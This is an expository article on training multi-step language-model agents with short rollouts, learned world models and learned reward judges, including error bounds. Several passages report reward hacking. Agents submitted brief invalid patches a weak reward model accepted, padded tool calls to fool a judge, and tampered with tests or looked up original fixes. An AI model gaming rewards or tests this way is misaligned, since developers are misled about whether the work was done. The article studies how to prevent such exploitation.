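# Short Rollouts and Truncated Horizons in Training Multi-Step Language-Model Agents

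## What are short rollouts, learned rewards and multi-step agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Developers of language models first applied the method mostly to single replies, where the model gives one answer to one prompt and receives one score. They now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results.

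Training an agent requires an environment and a way to score what the agent does. Both can be expensive, so developers sometimes replace one or the other with a learned model. Learned models make mistakes, and training that optimizes hard for reward tends to settle on the mistakes that increase it. Model-based reinforcement learning, an older line of work in which the learned part is a model of the environment, limits the damage by running that model only for short stretches, called short rollouts, that start from real situations. Several practices in agent training look similar, but it is much less clear that they limit the damage in the same way when the learned part is the score.

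### A bug-fixing agent

Suppose a developer wants an agent that repairs software, and a typical bug takes it 50 tool calls. The agent opens files, searches for a function, writes a script that reproduces the failure, edits the code, runs the tests, edits again, and submits a patch (a set of changed lines). *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents work in a loop. At each step, the agent writes a thought and an action, and the environment carries out the action and returns feedback. The loop ends when the agent submits its patch, which earns a reward of 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

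This example illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. The *state* is the full condition of the machine, including its files, installed packages and running processes. The agent never sees the full state. It receives an *observation*, such as the text printed by the last command, and must work from the history of its observations and actions so far. An *action* is one message or tool call, and a *step* (or turn) is an action together with the environment's response. The *transition dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, that takes a state and an action to the next state. The *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action given the history. Here the policy is the language model, and training changes its weights. The whole run from bug report to submitted patch is a *trajectory*, and one attempt at the task is an *episode*.

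The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older kind of language-model training as a degenerate case of this scheme. Each episode has one state (the prompt) and one action (the reply), so questions about horizons do not come up.

With 50 steps they do come up, and the *return* is where they enter the mathematics. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

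Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor γ can greatly change how much a late reward adds to the return from earlier steps. If the only reward is a 1 at the fiftieth step, it adds about 0.61 to the return from the first step with γ = 0.99, and about 0.08 with γ = 0.95. With γ = 0, it adds nothing to the return from any step before the fiftieth.

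Training then uses the returns to update the policy. Often the agent attempts the same bug several times, and training makes the actions in the attempts with higher returns more probable. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ten complete trajectories per problem. The share of the return that training assigns to an action is that action's *credit*.

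### Scores at the end and scores along the way

A reward of 0 or 1 for the finished patch is an *outcome reward*. An attempt with 48 sensible steps and one fatal typo gets the same 0 as an attempt that never found the right file. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys about 1,500 papers on long tasks and finds a recurring complaint that a single score at the end gives the learner less and less information as the task gets longer. The usual response is a *process reward*, a score for each step or segment. In the example, the agent might earn a reward for reproducing the failure and another for locating the faulty function. Zhang and colleagues include both kinds in one definition, with one reward for completing the task, another for progress at a step, and zero otherwise.

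The timing of a reward is easy to confuse with how its score is produced. Unit tests produce a score by running code, while a *learned reward* comes from a trained model or a language-model judge. *R2E-Gym* (2025) includes a model that reads the bug report, the agent's trajectory and the final patch, and outputs a probability that the patch is correct, without executing anything. This is a learned outcome reward. A judge that grades every tool call would be a learned process reward, and a script that checks after each edit whether the code still compiles would be a process reward that isn't learned. When someone reports that "process rewards" fixed a problem, readers therefore need to check whether the improvement came from the timing of the score or its source.

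### Two learned parts, two kinds of error

A *world model* is a learned predictor of what the environment will return after an action. Developers want one because training agents in real software environments takes thousands of containers, and each repository needs its own with the right dependencies. Sun and colleagues replace the containers with two models. One predicts what a command would print and whether it would exit with an error. The other replaces the final test run and produces a test report and a verdict. Learned parts can mislead an agent in two corresponding ways, since the first model can be wrong about what happens next and the second about how good the result is.

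The bug-fixing example can illustrate an error of the first kind. Suppose the developer uses a world model but keeps a fixed reward rule, which gives 1 if the last test command exits cleanly. Suppose also that the world model was trained on few patches that catch an exception and continue, and that it predicts a clean exit for all of them. A policy trained inside this model will learn to wrap the failing line in a catch-all handler. The reward rule is correct, but it is scoring a simulated test run, and on a real machine the tests would fail. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, name this as the central difficulty of optimizing a policy inside a learned model: the policy can exploit the model's errors, and its predicted return then no longer matches its true return. Out of this concern, Sun and colleagues keep file browsing and editing out of their world model,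 because a language model that simulates a file system may invent files.

For the second kind, suppose the agent has its real machine back, but a judge that looks only at the patch replaces the tests. Every line of output in the trajectory is now genuine. But if the judge overrates patches with neat formatting and a confident comment, the policy will learn to write such patches whether or not they fix the bug. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) lists stylistic patterns among the surface cues that can sway scores given without running the code.

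Agents have exploited learned rewards in cruder ways in real training runs. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent against a weaker version of their reward model, which output a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, the agent's trajectories suddenly became much shorter. It had learned to submit brief, invalid patches that the model marked as correct. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for general-purpose agents, the agent learned to fill its tool calls with strings of increasingly complicated code, which led the language-model judge to pass answers it should have failed.

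Agents can exploit a reward even when it isn't learned. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) report coding agents that looked up the original fix or tampered with the tests, and they argue that every check a developer can build is only a proxy for what people want. Still, the learned reward is the natural comparison for the learned world model, since both are fitted to data and can go wrong where the data were thin. Janner and colleagues learn both at once, using an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state and the reward together. But these networks learn the reward from values that the real environment supplied, and no environment supplies such values for most of what people want from a software agent.

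### Four quantities called "horizon"

The word "horizon" causes much of the confusion in this area, because writers use it for at least four numbers.

The *task horizon* is the number of steps the task takes. Chen and colleagues say it is a property of the task and its environment, not of the system attempting it. This is a useful but slight idealization, since one agent may need 30 calls where another needs 70. The *rollout length*, written k, is the number of steps simulated or executed from a given starting state, which need not be the start of the task. The *optimization horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards count towards an action's credit. Farquhar and colleagues set it to a single step in their method, so an action earns credit only from its own immediate score. The *interaction budget* is the maximum number of steps the agent may take in one episode. In *What Does Multi-Turn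 Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) write this budget as a cap T, separate from the task itself.

Developers can vary the turn budget. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a bug-fixing agent with at most 60 turns per episode in training and 150 in evaluation, on the same kind of task. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the environment reports the number of remaining turns at every step so the policy can plan within the budget. *Truncation* happens when an episode uses up its budget before the agent has submitted anything, which leaves the task unfinished and the value of the remaining steps unknown. Training can score a truncated episode as a failure or use *bootstrapping*, which fills in an estimate of the missing value.

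The example below uses invented figures to show that the four numbers are independent. A developer collects real episodes of the bug-fixing agent and also trains the policy on simulated rollouts that start from states in those episodes. Bootstrapping supplies the value of everything after a rollout ends.

| Change | Task horizon | Rollout length | Optimization horizon | Interaction budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
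| Starting point | 50 | 10 | to the end of the task | 60 |
| Choose an easier bug | **20** | 10 | to the end of the task | 60 |
| Simulate fewer steps at a time | 50 | **3** | to the end of the task | 60 |
| Credit each action with its own score only | 50 | 10 | **1 step** | 60 |
| Stop real episodes sooner | 50 | 10 | to the end of the task | **30** |

Only the second row has a smaller problem. In the last row, the bug still takes 50 steps to fix, but the agent no longer has enough steps to do so.

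The numbers do run together in simpler set-ups, which may be why one word has had to serve for all of them. If an agent trains only in the real environment and always starts from the bug report, then a budget of 30 also limits every rollout to 30 steps, and no action can earn credit from a later step than that. They come apart once rollouts can begin in the middle of a task or an estimate can stand in for the part that was not run. (A further usage, the "time horizon" in measurements of AI progress, refers to the length of task that an agent can complete at some fixed reliability. Its unit is hours of human work, and it has no direct bearing on any of the four.)

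### What would count as the same role

Short-rollout methods run the learned world model for only k steps at a time, starting each run from a state the agent reached in the real environment. This leaves few steps for the model's errors to compound, or for the policy to reach states where the model predicts better outcomes than the real environment would give.

Janner and colleagues, whose model-based policy optimization is the standard version, aim to "disentangle the task horizon and model horizon". Their method reduces only one of the four numbers, rollout length. The task stays the same length, and the optimization horizon does too because the method also learns an estimate of long-run value.

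Three techniques in agent training could be the counterpart on the reward side. A process reward scores the pieces of a long trajectory separately. Truncation, in a broad sense, shortens either the episode (a smaller interaction budget) or the credit (a smaller optimization horizon). A *checkpoint* is a saved environment state with the matching agent context, from which execution can resume. The checkpoint looks most like the original because rollouts from it begin in the middle of a real task. The process reward looks least like it because scoring every step does not by itself shorten any of the four horizons. Unless the developer also truncates the credit, the first action still receives a share of all 50 scores.

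All three practices resemble the short rollout, but they have uses unrelated to errors in learned components. The 60-turn cap in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* limits the resources needed to collect several attempts per bug, and process rewards became popular because they give the learner more feedback. These are good reasons to adopt the practices, but they don't make them counterparts of the short rollout, whose purpose is to stop the optimizer from exploiting a learned component's errors.

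We can test whether a practice serves that purpose by comparing the return measured in training, which depends on the learned part, with the true return. Exploitation occurs when the measured return rises because the gap between the two is widening. A practice plays the same role as short rollouts if it stops a policy that seeks out the learned part's errors from scoring better in training than a policy that does the task. It must do this at a given level of real performance, because almost any restriction that makes the agent less capable overall also reduces exploitation.

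For the bug-fixing agent, a judge that scores 50 separate steps can be fooled 50 times, so process rewards pass the test only if the agent gains less by fooling the judge step by step than by fooling it once over the finished patch. Truncation helps if the exploit needs more steps than the cut allows. The exploit that Sun and colleagues found needed very few, so a lower cap on turns would probably not have prevented it. Restarting from a checkpoint restores the files exactly as they were, which removes any false details a world model had generated. But a judge that overrates neat patches will still overrate them after the restart, unless its scores happen to be more accurate in the restored states than in the states the policy reaches by itself.

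## How do short rollouts from real states limit a learned model's errors?

A short rollout limits a world model's errors by reducing how many predictions the model makes in a row. At the first step from a real state, the model's input is correct and only its prediction can be wrong. At the second step, its input is its own first prediction, and by the fiftieth it may be predicting from a situation that could never occur. This buildup of errors is called *compounding error*. *HaM-World* (2026), which proposes a world model for simulated robots, describes one way it happens, in which a small shrinkage in each prediction accumulates until states that should be distinct have merged. Stopping after k steps and restarting from another real state discards the accumulated error.

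The model still makes mistakes within those k steps, and a policy can exploit them. The choice of k therefore matters, but theoretical and experimental results on how large it should be are less consistent than the popularity of short rollouts suggests.

### From Dyna to model-based policy optimization

Mixing real and simulated experience goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how it works. After each real action, the agent updates its value estimates and records the outcome in a model. It then makes K more updates using the model's predictions for states and actions the agent has already tried. K does not affect rollout length, because every simulated transition in Dyna is one step long. In Sutton's maze experiment, an agent with K = 50 was close to the best route after about three episodes, while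 an agent with K = 0 needed about 25.

One-step rollouts do not protect an agent from a model whose single-step predictions are wrong. In another of Rawat's simulations, the only gap in a maze wall moves after 1,000 of 3,000 steps. The agent with K = 50 reached the goal about 42 times before the move and about 10 times in the 2,000 steps after it. All the agents had to find a new route, but this one was also practising on a model that still contained the old gap.

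Janner and colleagues treat Dyna as the special case k = 1 of their own method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO replaces Dyna's lookup table with neural networks and lets the rollouts run for k steps:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and every transition goes into a buffer.
2. The ensemble, which has seven neural networks, trains on the buffer, each network on a different random resample of it. Each network outputs a normal distribution, and the networks tend to disagree where data are scarce.
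3. The algorithm draws states at random from the buffer, 400 for every real step.
4. From each of these real states, the current policy acts for k steps inside the model. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction, and the results go into a second buffer.
5. The policy trains on the simulated transitions, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step. Then the loop repeats, and the networks retrain every 1,000 real steps.

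The training algorithm in the last step is soft actor-critic (SAC), which normally learns from real transitions alone. SAC has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the long-run value of each action. Rollouts can be short without making the agent short-sighted because the critic estimates the value of what happens after step k. That estimate can also be wrong, which is a problem for any method that cuts rollouts short.

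### Three bounds

Janner and colleagues look for a guarantee that the true return is at least the return measured in the model minus some penalty. If training then raises the model return by more than the penalty, the true return must have improved too. Four quantities determine the penalty:

- *m*, the model error, is the distance between the model's predictions and the real transitions, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1.
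- *d*, the policy shift, is the same kind of distance between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the data-collecting policy, taken at the state where they differ most.
- *R* is the largest possible reward in one step.
- *γ* is the discount factor.

Theorem 4.1 covers rollouts that run through the model for the whole task:

true return ≥ model return − 2γR(m + 2d)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rd/(1 − γ)

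The denominator is squared because model errors compound. If the model differs from the environment by at most m at each step, then after t steps the two distributions over states can differ by up to tm. The discounted sum of these differences over the whole task is γm/(1 − γ)². The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that still matter, and it equals 100 when γ = 0.99. Doubling the effective horizon therefore roughly quadruples the penalty for model error.

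Theorem 4.2 covers branched rollouts. The return it uses belongs to a composite trajectory, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branch point and the current policy then acts in the model for k steps:

true return ≥ branched return − 2R [ γᵏ⁺¹d/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)d/(1 − γ) + k(m + 2d)/(1 − γ) ]

The model's predictions now form a chain of at most k steps, so the difference they cause stops growing at km, and the model error is divided by (1 − γ) only once. This is the formal argument for short rollouts. However, the states before the branch come from the old policy. The terms with γᵏ measure the mismatch between the old and current policies, and they shrink as k grows because the current policy chooses the actions for more of the trajectory.

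The penalty in Theorem 4.2 is smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all, so the theorem does not by itself justify short rollouts. Lengthening a rollout from k to k + 1 steps reduces the mismatch terms by γᵏd/(1 − γ), which is never more than d/(1 − γ), but adds (m + 2d)/(1 − γ) to the model-error term, which is at least twice as much. The penalty therefore rises with every step, whatever the discount factor and however accurate the model. Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to a pessimistic assumption about how the model behaves on new data.

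The assumption is that a model with error m on the old policy's states may have an error of m + 2d on the current policy's states. Theorem 4.3 drops it and uses the error on the current policy's states directly, written m′:

true return ≥ branched return − 2R [ γᵏ⁺¹d/(1 − γ)² + γᵏd/(1 − γ) + km′/(1 − γ) ]

(The paper's main text defines m′ with the old policy's states, but the proof in its appendix uses the current policy's, and the argument needs that version.)

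The theory doesn't give a value for m′, so Janner and colleagues measured it. They trained a model on one policy's data, continued to optimize the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error on each later policy. The error rose as the policy moved further from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This suggests a linear estimate, in which m′ is m plus d times the measured rate of increase. Theorem 4.2 in effect fixes the rate at 2, whereas a k above 0 requires m′ to be smaller than d and hence a rate below 1. The theorems alone therefore give no reason to prefer one simulated step to none, and only this measured estimate of how well the model generalizes justifies using it.

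All three proofs also use the same reward function for real and simulated trajectories, even though MBPO learns the reward along with the dynamics. They bound the harm from wrong predictions of the next state. If the reward function were wrong in the same way for both kinds of trajectory, the penalty would not include that error.

### What the third bound implies for k

The two mismatch terms in Theorem 4.3 add up to γᵏd/(1 − γ)². One more step lowers the penalty exactly when γᵏd is greater than m′, so the best k depends only on the discount factor and the ratio of model error to policy shift. The table below shows this for γ = 0.99, a policy shift of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1.

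| Model error as a share of policy shift | Best k | Penalty at the best k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 199 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 169 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 66 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, so no policy could improve enough to offset a penalty of 199, and the bound guarantees no improvement. The choice of k also hardly affects the penalty, which is 200 with no model at all. Much of the looseness comes from letting the total variation distance between two distributions grow in proportion to time. At 0.01 per step it passes 1 after 100 steps, although total variation can never exceed 1. The bound is still useful as a guide to what k should depend on.

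With the rate of increase held fixed below 1, the bound favors longer rollouts as the policy shift grows. This is because the alternative to the model is real data from an old policy, which become less relevant as the policy changes. The bound favors short rollouts only when the model is fairly inaccurate. In the last row, where the model's error is a tenth of the policy shift, the best rollout is 230 steps long.

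### What happened in the experiments

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, using tasks of up to 1,000 steps. Several earlier methods had started their simulated rollouts at the beginning of the task, so longer tasks meant longer rollouts, and researchers had evaluated these methods on shortened versions of the benchmarks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO makes far more updates per real step than SAC normally does, so Janner and colleagues also ran SAC with equally frequent updates and no model on Hopper, a one-legged robot. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of MBPO's gain came from the simulated data.

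Janner and colleagues also compared rollout lengths on Hopper. The best schedule kept k at 1 for the first 20 epochs and then raised it steadily to 15 by epoch 100, as the model improved. Fixing k at 1 kept much of the benefit and beat recent methods that ran longer rollouts from the start of the task. Rollouts of 200 steps worked worse than shorter ones, even though the researchers judged the model accurate enough to produce them. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

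One-step rollouts (k = 1) work well, which doesn't quite fit the theory, where a model good enough to use at all should usually be run for more than one step. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from trying the current policy's actions in many real states, and comparatively little from simulating further steps.

To check for exploitation, Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment and compared the returns. The returns were highly correlated, and they conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. In their other environments, the model tended to underestimate the real return, which is the opposite of what exploitation would produce. This evidence is relevant because it compares the return available during training with the true one, but it is not a controlled test of rollout length. They did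 not run the same comparison for a policy trained on long rollouts, Hopper's model was unusually accurate, and the ensemble may have prevented some exploitation by itself. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the more careful claim that short rollouts and an ensemble together are enough to prevent exploitation.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

MBPO gives every rollout the same length at a given point in training. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) object that the model is more accurate in some states than in others. For example, a model may be very accurate when a robot is walking steadily but very inaccurate when it is falling, so a single rollout length would be too short for walking and too long for falling.

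Frauenknecht and colleagues measure how much the networks in the ensemble disagree about each predicted step and end the rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold. Their bound has the same compounding sum as before, but the sum includes only the steps before a rollout leaves the region where the model is accurate, and it uses the largest error inside that region. The bound requires both the simulated rollout and its real counterpart to stay in the region. In practice, the algorithm has access only to the simulated one, so it assumes that the two remain close. The paper reports faster learning and better final performance than the leading methods of this type on MuJoCo tasks.

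Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a sensible signal of errors that come from too little data, because networks trained on different samples will make different predictions where data are missing. It is a much weaker signal of errors that the networks share. For example, if the data contain no failed patches that catch an exception, every network may confidently predict that such a patch will succeed, and the rollout will continue.

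### A shorter planning horizon

Another remedy for an imperfect model leaves the rollouts alone and makes the agent care less about distant rewards. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns a model from a fixed set of data, computes the best policy for that model, and then uses the policy in the real environment. The agent is judged with the true discount factor γ but plans with a smaller one, written g. They build on a bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 for the return that the agent loses by planning in this way:

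loss ≤ R(γ − g)/((1 − γ)(1 − g)) + 2R/(1 − g)² × √( log(2SAP/δ)/2n )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples of each transition, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount g under some set of transitions. The term with (γ − g) is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, and it disappears when g = γ. The square-root term is the loss from fitting a policy to an inaccurate model. It falls as the data increase and rises with g, partly because a planner with a longer horizon has more policies to choose from, and so more ways to fit the model's errors. This is a form of overfitting, like a flexible statistical model fitting the noise in its data.

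Since one source of loss falls as g grows and the other rises, the total loss should be U-shaped in g. Arumugam and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories, with 1,000 datasets of each size. Intermediate values of g gave the smallest loss, and the best value rose with the amount of data. As with MBPO, the experiments supported the idea better than the bound did. On the same family of problems, the bound is lowest at g = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at g = 0.99 with more than 900,000, and it is U-shaped only between those sample sizes.

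They then kept the horizon fixed and had the planner look for the best policy among those that act at random some fraction of the time. A moderate fraction worked best, and the resulting curve was nearly a mirror image of the earlier one. A short planning horizon thus seems to be one of several ways to stop a policy from fitting a model too closely.

A smaller planning discount shortens the optimization horizon, but MBPO does not. This matters for long tasks. If the bug-fixing agent's only reward comes at step 50, planning with g = 0.8 multiplies that reward by about 0.00002 at the first step, so the agent would have almost no incentive to choose good early actions.

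When g = 0, the planner counts only the immediate reward and does not use the transition model, so errors in that model cannot affect it. It picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so an error in the reward can lead it to the wrong action. The bound does not account for reward errors because it assumes the reward function is known.

### Are short rollouts necessary?

Short rollouts are not always enough. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with one-step rollouts (k = 1) on two collections of simulated control tasks that use the same physics engine. On six OpenAI Gym tasks, it consistently beat SAC and learned as fast as the original version with longer rollouts. With the same settings on 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, it did no better than a random policy on six of them, although SAC learned all six.

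Rollout length can't be the cause of these failures, because the rollouts were already only one step long. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the size of the model's errors relative to the true next observation and reward. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks but above 25% on the six tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% on the hopping tasks among those six. They conclude that even a single simulated step is unrealistic in many of these environments. But they also note that errors are not larger in every Control Suite task than in Gym, so the percentage alone does not explain the failures. A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), keeps rollouts at one step to rule out errors accumulating within them. It traces the failures to other features of how MBPO uses simulated data, and reports that simple changes restored performance in a representative environment.

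The more surprising challenge to short rollouts comes from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026), which uses very long ones. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything in the real environment. Offline methods that use a learned model usually combine short rollouts with explicit pessimism, such as a penalty on the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Ni and colleagues remove the pessimism and find that rollouts then have to be long.

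Long rollouts can help in offline training because they reduce the critic's influence on the training target. The critic tends to overrate actions that the dataset does not contain, and the policy then learns to choose those actions. In a rollout of H steps, the target is the sum of the simulated rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. With γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.99 after one step and only about 0.13 after 200. Relying more on the simulated rewards improves the target as long as the model remains more accurate than the critic.

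To make the model accurate for that long, Ni and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 networks and keep the same network for a whole rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at each step. They also normalize the values inside each network. Without this, predicted states on one running task grew out of control after about ten steps. A rollout ends when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the real dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

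Lowering the disagreement threshold shortens the rollouts. When the threshold was lowered from the maximum disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Across all the benchmarks, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets, where the critic's estimates were far above the returns the policies actually earned. Ensemble size mattered less, with the locomotion average falling to 65.9 for an ensemble of five.

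This result shows that long rollouts can work, but not that they work better. The best competing method, which is pessimistic, averaged 83.6 on the same locomotion datasets. On maze tasks, where contact with the walls is hard to model, Ni and colleagues' method scored 28.8, while the best model-based alternative scored 64.9. Their method beat all earlier methods on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. The collapse at shorter lengths occurred in a method without a pessimistic penalty, so it doesn't show that short rollouts fail in general.

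Short rollouts are not strictly necessary. A longer rollout accumulates more model error but relies less on the critic's estimate of the remaining return. Janner and colleagues used small ensembles and could keep collecting real data. In that setting the model's error was the greater concern, so stopping early was sensible. With a better model and a worse critic, the critic's error matters more, which favors longer rollouts. A small fixed rollout length k is a crude way to keep rollouts where the model is accurate, and a direct test of the model's uncertainty can replace it.

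Research has supported starting rollouts from real states more consistently than keeping them short. Ni and colleagues also start their rollouts at states drawn from anywhere in the real trajectories. They argue that if every rollout began at the start of the task, accumulated errors would make later states hard to reach, so the policy would rarely practise in them. Even rollouts of several hundred steps need real data from the middle of the task.

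## Do errors in a learned reward build up over a trajectory in the same way?

Errors in a learned reward do not compound as a world model's do, because the judge that assigns the reward does not work from its own earlier outputs. When the judge overrates an edit, the edit still changes the files as it normally would, and the judge bases its next score on an accurate record of what happened. The judge can still overrate fifty steps in a row, but none of those errors causes the next.

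Judges can still become less accurate as a trajectory goes on, because the agent's actions determine which states the judge scores. Once training has changed the agent's behavior, every step is another chance for the agent to do something that was not in the judge's training data, and the effects may last for the rest of the task.

### A bound for judge errors

In most language-model training, the setup is close to one where every action runs in the real environment and only the reward is learned. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that when a model writes text, the transitions are known exactly, since the next state is the old text plus one more token. The reward is missing, and developers have to construct it from data. An agent's tools are less predictable, but developers don't need to predict what the tools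 will do if they actually run them.

The simulation lemma, the standard result on errors in a learned model, covers errors in both the dynamics and the reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that multiplies the dynamics error by the square of the effective horizon but the reward error only by the horizon itself. It concludes that reward error is "not severe compared to the model error". But the lemma uses the largest reward error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure for a judge of agent trajectories. The survey also gives a second version, which measures the model's error on the data-collecting policy's states and adds a penalty for policy shift. This version omits reward error as inessential, but for an agent trained in a real environment, reward error is the only error left, so the bound must include it.

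The derivation that follows is this text's own, although its first half agrees with the lemma. Suppose that at every step the judge's absolute error, averaged over what the current policy does, is at most e. The judged return and the true return then differ by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

This is linear in the effective horizon.

Unfortunately, developers rarely know e for the current policy. They fitted and checked the judge on trajectories from an older one. Let e now stand for the error on the older policy's data, p for the policy shift (in total variation, as in the bounds for world models), and B for the largest error the judge can make anywhere. If the judge and the true reward both give scores between 0 and 1, B is 1. At the first step the two policies choose differently with probability at most p. By step t they have had t chances to part, so their distributions over states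 and actions differ by at most tp. Where they differ, the judge's error could be as large as B, and its average error at step t is therefore at most e + tpB. Adding up the discounted steps gives

|judged return − true return| ≤ e/(1 − γ) + Bp/(1 − γ)²

The second term again contains the squared horizon, but here it multiplies the policy shift, not the judge's measured error. This term is zero if the policy never changes, whereas a world model's error would still grow with the square of the horizon.

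In the bug-fixing example, suppose the judge was trained on runs from an agent that only edited existing files. The newer agent sometimes creates a helper module at step 8. Every later test run and import involves that module, so for the remaining 42 steps the judge is scoring states unlike those in its training data, even if the old agent would have taken all the same later actions. The same reasoning applies to any score learned from an earlier policy's behavior, including preference models in multi-turn training.

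The two terms correspond to two ways an evaluator can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes both. An evaluator can give very different behaviors the same score, for example a valid proof and a fabricated one. This error belongs to the first term because it can occur even where the training data has good coverage, so staying close to familiar states doesn't remove it. The second term covers errors that arise when strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

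Both terms use absolute errors, which makes the bound pessimistic for a policy chosen without reference to the judge, because the judge will overrate some steps and underrate others, and these errors partly cancel. Training removes much of this cancellation because it favors the overrated steps.

### Fifty steps in one run or in ten windows

For a task of 50 steps without discounting, with e = p = 0.01 and B = 1, the judge's average error is at most 0.02 at the first step and 0.51 at the last. Over all 50 steps, the first term adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 and the second adds 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 12.75. The judged return could therefore be wrong by up to 13.25, when the largest possible return is 50.

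Nearly all of the 13.25 comes from the policy shift. Without the shift, the judge could be wrong by at most 0.5, while a world model with an error of 0.01 per step could be wrong by up to 12.25. The two errors have different units, so this compares how they grow, not how serious they are. The 13.25 bound is somewhat loose. The chance that the two policies have diverged by step t is at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is less than 0.01t, and using this smaller value lowers the total to about 11.4. The classical dynamics bound is loose as well. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) derives a tight version that grows less than proportionally with the model's error.

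Splitting the task into ten windows of five steps, each starting from a state that the old policy reached, gives the current policy only five chances to depart from familiar behavior before the next restart. Each window contributes 5 × 0.01 from the first term and 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) from the second, or 0.2, so the ten windows total 2.0.

This looks like a large improvement on 13.25, and it is the best argument for carrying short rollouts over to learned rewards. But the two numbers bound errors in different quantities. The windows measure how the current policy performs for five steps at a time from the old policy's states. They leave out the value of where each window ends, so a careless edit at step 10 that causes trouble at step 40 costs nothing. They also skip whatever the current policy would have done before each window began. The same counting argument limits how far the true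 return over the windows can be from the true return of a complete run:

| Window length | Largest error in the judged return | Largest difference between windows and a full run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.25 | 13.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 11.25 | 13.25 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 10.0 | 13.25 |
| 25 | 7.0 | 6.25 | 13.25 |
| 50 | 13.25 | 0 | 13.25 |

The sum is the same in every row, so short windows don't improve the guarantee about the whole task. They move uncertainty out of the score that training maximizes and into consequences that training ignores. That can still help a developer who worries about exploitation, since a policy can't learn to reach states where the judge overrates it if no window is long enough to get there. But short windows are a poor choice if the task depends on early choices whose benefits come late. Bootstrapping could restore the missing value, but an estimate learned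 from the same judge's scores would also reintroduce the judge's errors.

Windows also don't stop an exploit that takes a single step. The bound of 1.0 for one-step windows holds only while p stays at 0.01. If the judge gives the maximum score to a useless action available in every state, each update can make that action more likely until the policy always takes it. By then p is close to 1, and the judge could be wrong by nearly all 50 points at any window length.

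Limiting the policy shift reduces the second term more directly. With p = 0.001, the bound for a full 50-step run is 1.775, lower than for the ten windows, and the run needs no restarts. Refitting the judge on the current policy's trajectories, as MBPO does with its world model, also helps because it resets the shift to zero.

### A single judge at the end

Errors in a learned outcome reward don't add up over a trajectory. A judge that scores only the final patch makes one error per trajectory, whether the agent took 5 steps or 500. For any given policy, the error in expected return is at most the judge's average error on the patches that policy submits.

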